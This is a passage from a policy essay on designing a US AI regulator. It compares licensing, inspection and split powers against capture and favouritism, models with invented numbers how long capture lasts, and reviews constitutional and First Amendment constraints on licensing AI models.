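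| A president favours an ally | Weak: the president can approve the ally's model and delay its rivals. | Strong until the president has appointed a majority. | Partial: it has no approvals to trade and can expose favours, but cannot prevent them. | Partial: the president cannot block a rival without a finding, but can let a dangerous ally through. |
| A company head hides misuse | Partial: it works unless the company head is the president's friend. | Strong: it can search the company and stop the model. | Partial: it can reveal the misuse, but someone else must end it. | Fairly strong: it fails if the official protects the company. |
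| A faction controls the regulator | Partial: a new president can remove the faction, but the current one may lead it. | Weak: the faction keeps its veto after losing elections. | Fairly strong: slanted reports do harm, but they block nothing and others can answer them. | Fairly strong: a faction in one body cannot block a model alone. |
| Industry captures the regulator | Weak: a company needs to win over only the president or one official. | Weak: insulation leaves most of industry's influence in place. | Partial: a captured inspector can hide dangers but cannot keep rivals out. | Mixed: blocking a rival takes both bodies, but saving a dangerous model takes only one. |

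An independent regulator that can refuse licenses works best against a company head and worst against a faction. Both results follow from its ability to act against powerful people without anyone's approval, whether its reasons are good or bad. Taking away its veto reduces both the protection it offers and the danger it poses.

The insulated inspector has no weak rating in the table, but it depends on others to act on its reports. Inspection may be enough against favouritism, which does its damage over months or years, but it is a poor defence against a company head who could use a secret model to seize power within weeks. Anyone who thinks such a seizure is plausible has good reason to want someone to hold a veto, and splitting powers is probably the safest way to provide one.

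### How much rarer must capture become?

A calculation with invented numbers shows what insulation has to achieve. Suppose one presidency in five abuses control over access to AI. If the president controls the regulator, abuse fills 20 percent of the time. Now suppose an insulated regulator stays honest for 40 years on average before someone captures it, and the capture then lasts 10 years on average. Abuse fills

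10 / (40 + 10) = 20 percent

of the time as well, so insulation has achieved nothing.

The reason is that insulation makes abuse half as frequent but twice as long, so the two effects cancel out. If every four-year presidency has the same one-in-five chance of being abusive, whatever came before, honest periods last 20 years on average and abusive ones last 5, so a new abusive period begins every 25 years. Under the insulated regulator, one begins every 50 years but lasts 10. Insulation is worth having only if it reduces the frequency of capture by a larger factor than it lengthens each episode.

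More generally, let *H* be the average honest period, *C* the average captured period and *p* the share of presidencies that abuse the power. Insulation reduces the time under abuse if

*C* / (*H* + *C*) < *p*.

When *p* is 20 percent, *H* has to be more than four times *C*. If capture lasted 20 years instead of 10, abuse would occur a third of the time. If an expiry date in the law cut capture to 5 years, abuse would occur 11 percent of the time. Congress may find it easier to shorten capture than to prevent it.

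The calculation includes how many years the regulator is captured, but not what it can do in those years. A captured inspector would do less harm per year than a captured licensor, so giving up the veto could be worthwhile even if it didn't make capture rarer. Ten consecutive years of capture may also be worse than two separate periods of five, because a faction has more time to change the rules in its favour.

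Splitting powers protects better against wrongly blocking a rival than against letting an ally's dangerous model through. Suppose, using the same invented numbers, that the inspector and the official are each corrupt 20 percent of the time, independently. Wrongful blocking requires both to be corrupt, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of the time. Letting the dangerous model through requires only one, and at least one is corrupt 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36 percent of the time. In 16 of those 36 percentage points the inspector is honest and can publish the danger, so publication is an essential part of the design. In practice, wrongful blocking would probably be possible more than 4 percent of the time, since a president or company that corrupts one body will often try to corrupt the other.

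### What the Constitution allows

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a regulator whose leaders the president cannot fire at will is on safer legal ground if it inspects AI companies than if it licenses them. However, an inspector that belonged to Congress might need a committee's subpoena to obtain a company's records.

Splitting powers could also create a constitutional problem. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down part of a budget law that let the head of the Government Accountability Office, whom Congress can remove, dictate spending cuts to the president. A court might object similarly if an office in Congress had to agree to every order blocking a model. Congress could instead require the official who issues the orders to publish the inspector's finding and explain in writing any decision that contradicts it. A president could still block a rival's model, but a judge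 would have the inspector's contrary finding as evidence.

Any licence must also respect the First Amendment, which protects free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which favours restricting dangerous models, argues that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The nearest precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence in the 1990s to publish an encryption program. A district court and then a panel of appeals judges sided with him. The panel objected to the officials' unlimited discretion and the lack of prompt court review, but limited its ruling to source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The appeals court later withdrew the opinion, so the question remains open.

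Even if releasing a model counts as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licence with fair procedures. The Supreme Court described such procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly and justify any ban, and a judge must be able to review the decision promptly. If those rules applied to AI models, courts might strike down the FRONTIER Act's bar on early court review. A regulator that only published its own findings would avoid most of this problem because it would not block any releases.

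Mark and Scher also argue that Congress would have to authorise licensing in a new law. Courts are sceptical when an agency relies on an old, general law to decide a question of great economic or political importance. That makes it legally risky for a president to use export controls to create a licensing system, if a company is willing to sue.

Due process usually entitles a company to notice and a hearing before the government revokes its licence, but a company still waiting for a licence has a weaker claim to these protections. An official who wanted to hurt a developer would therefore do better to delay a licence than to revoke one. Mark and Scher recommend that regulators define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins.

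They worry more that the usual procedure for making federal rules may be too slow for AI. Congress could let the regulator update its technical tests quickly but require the slower procedure for changing how much risk justifies a veto.
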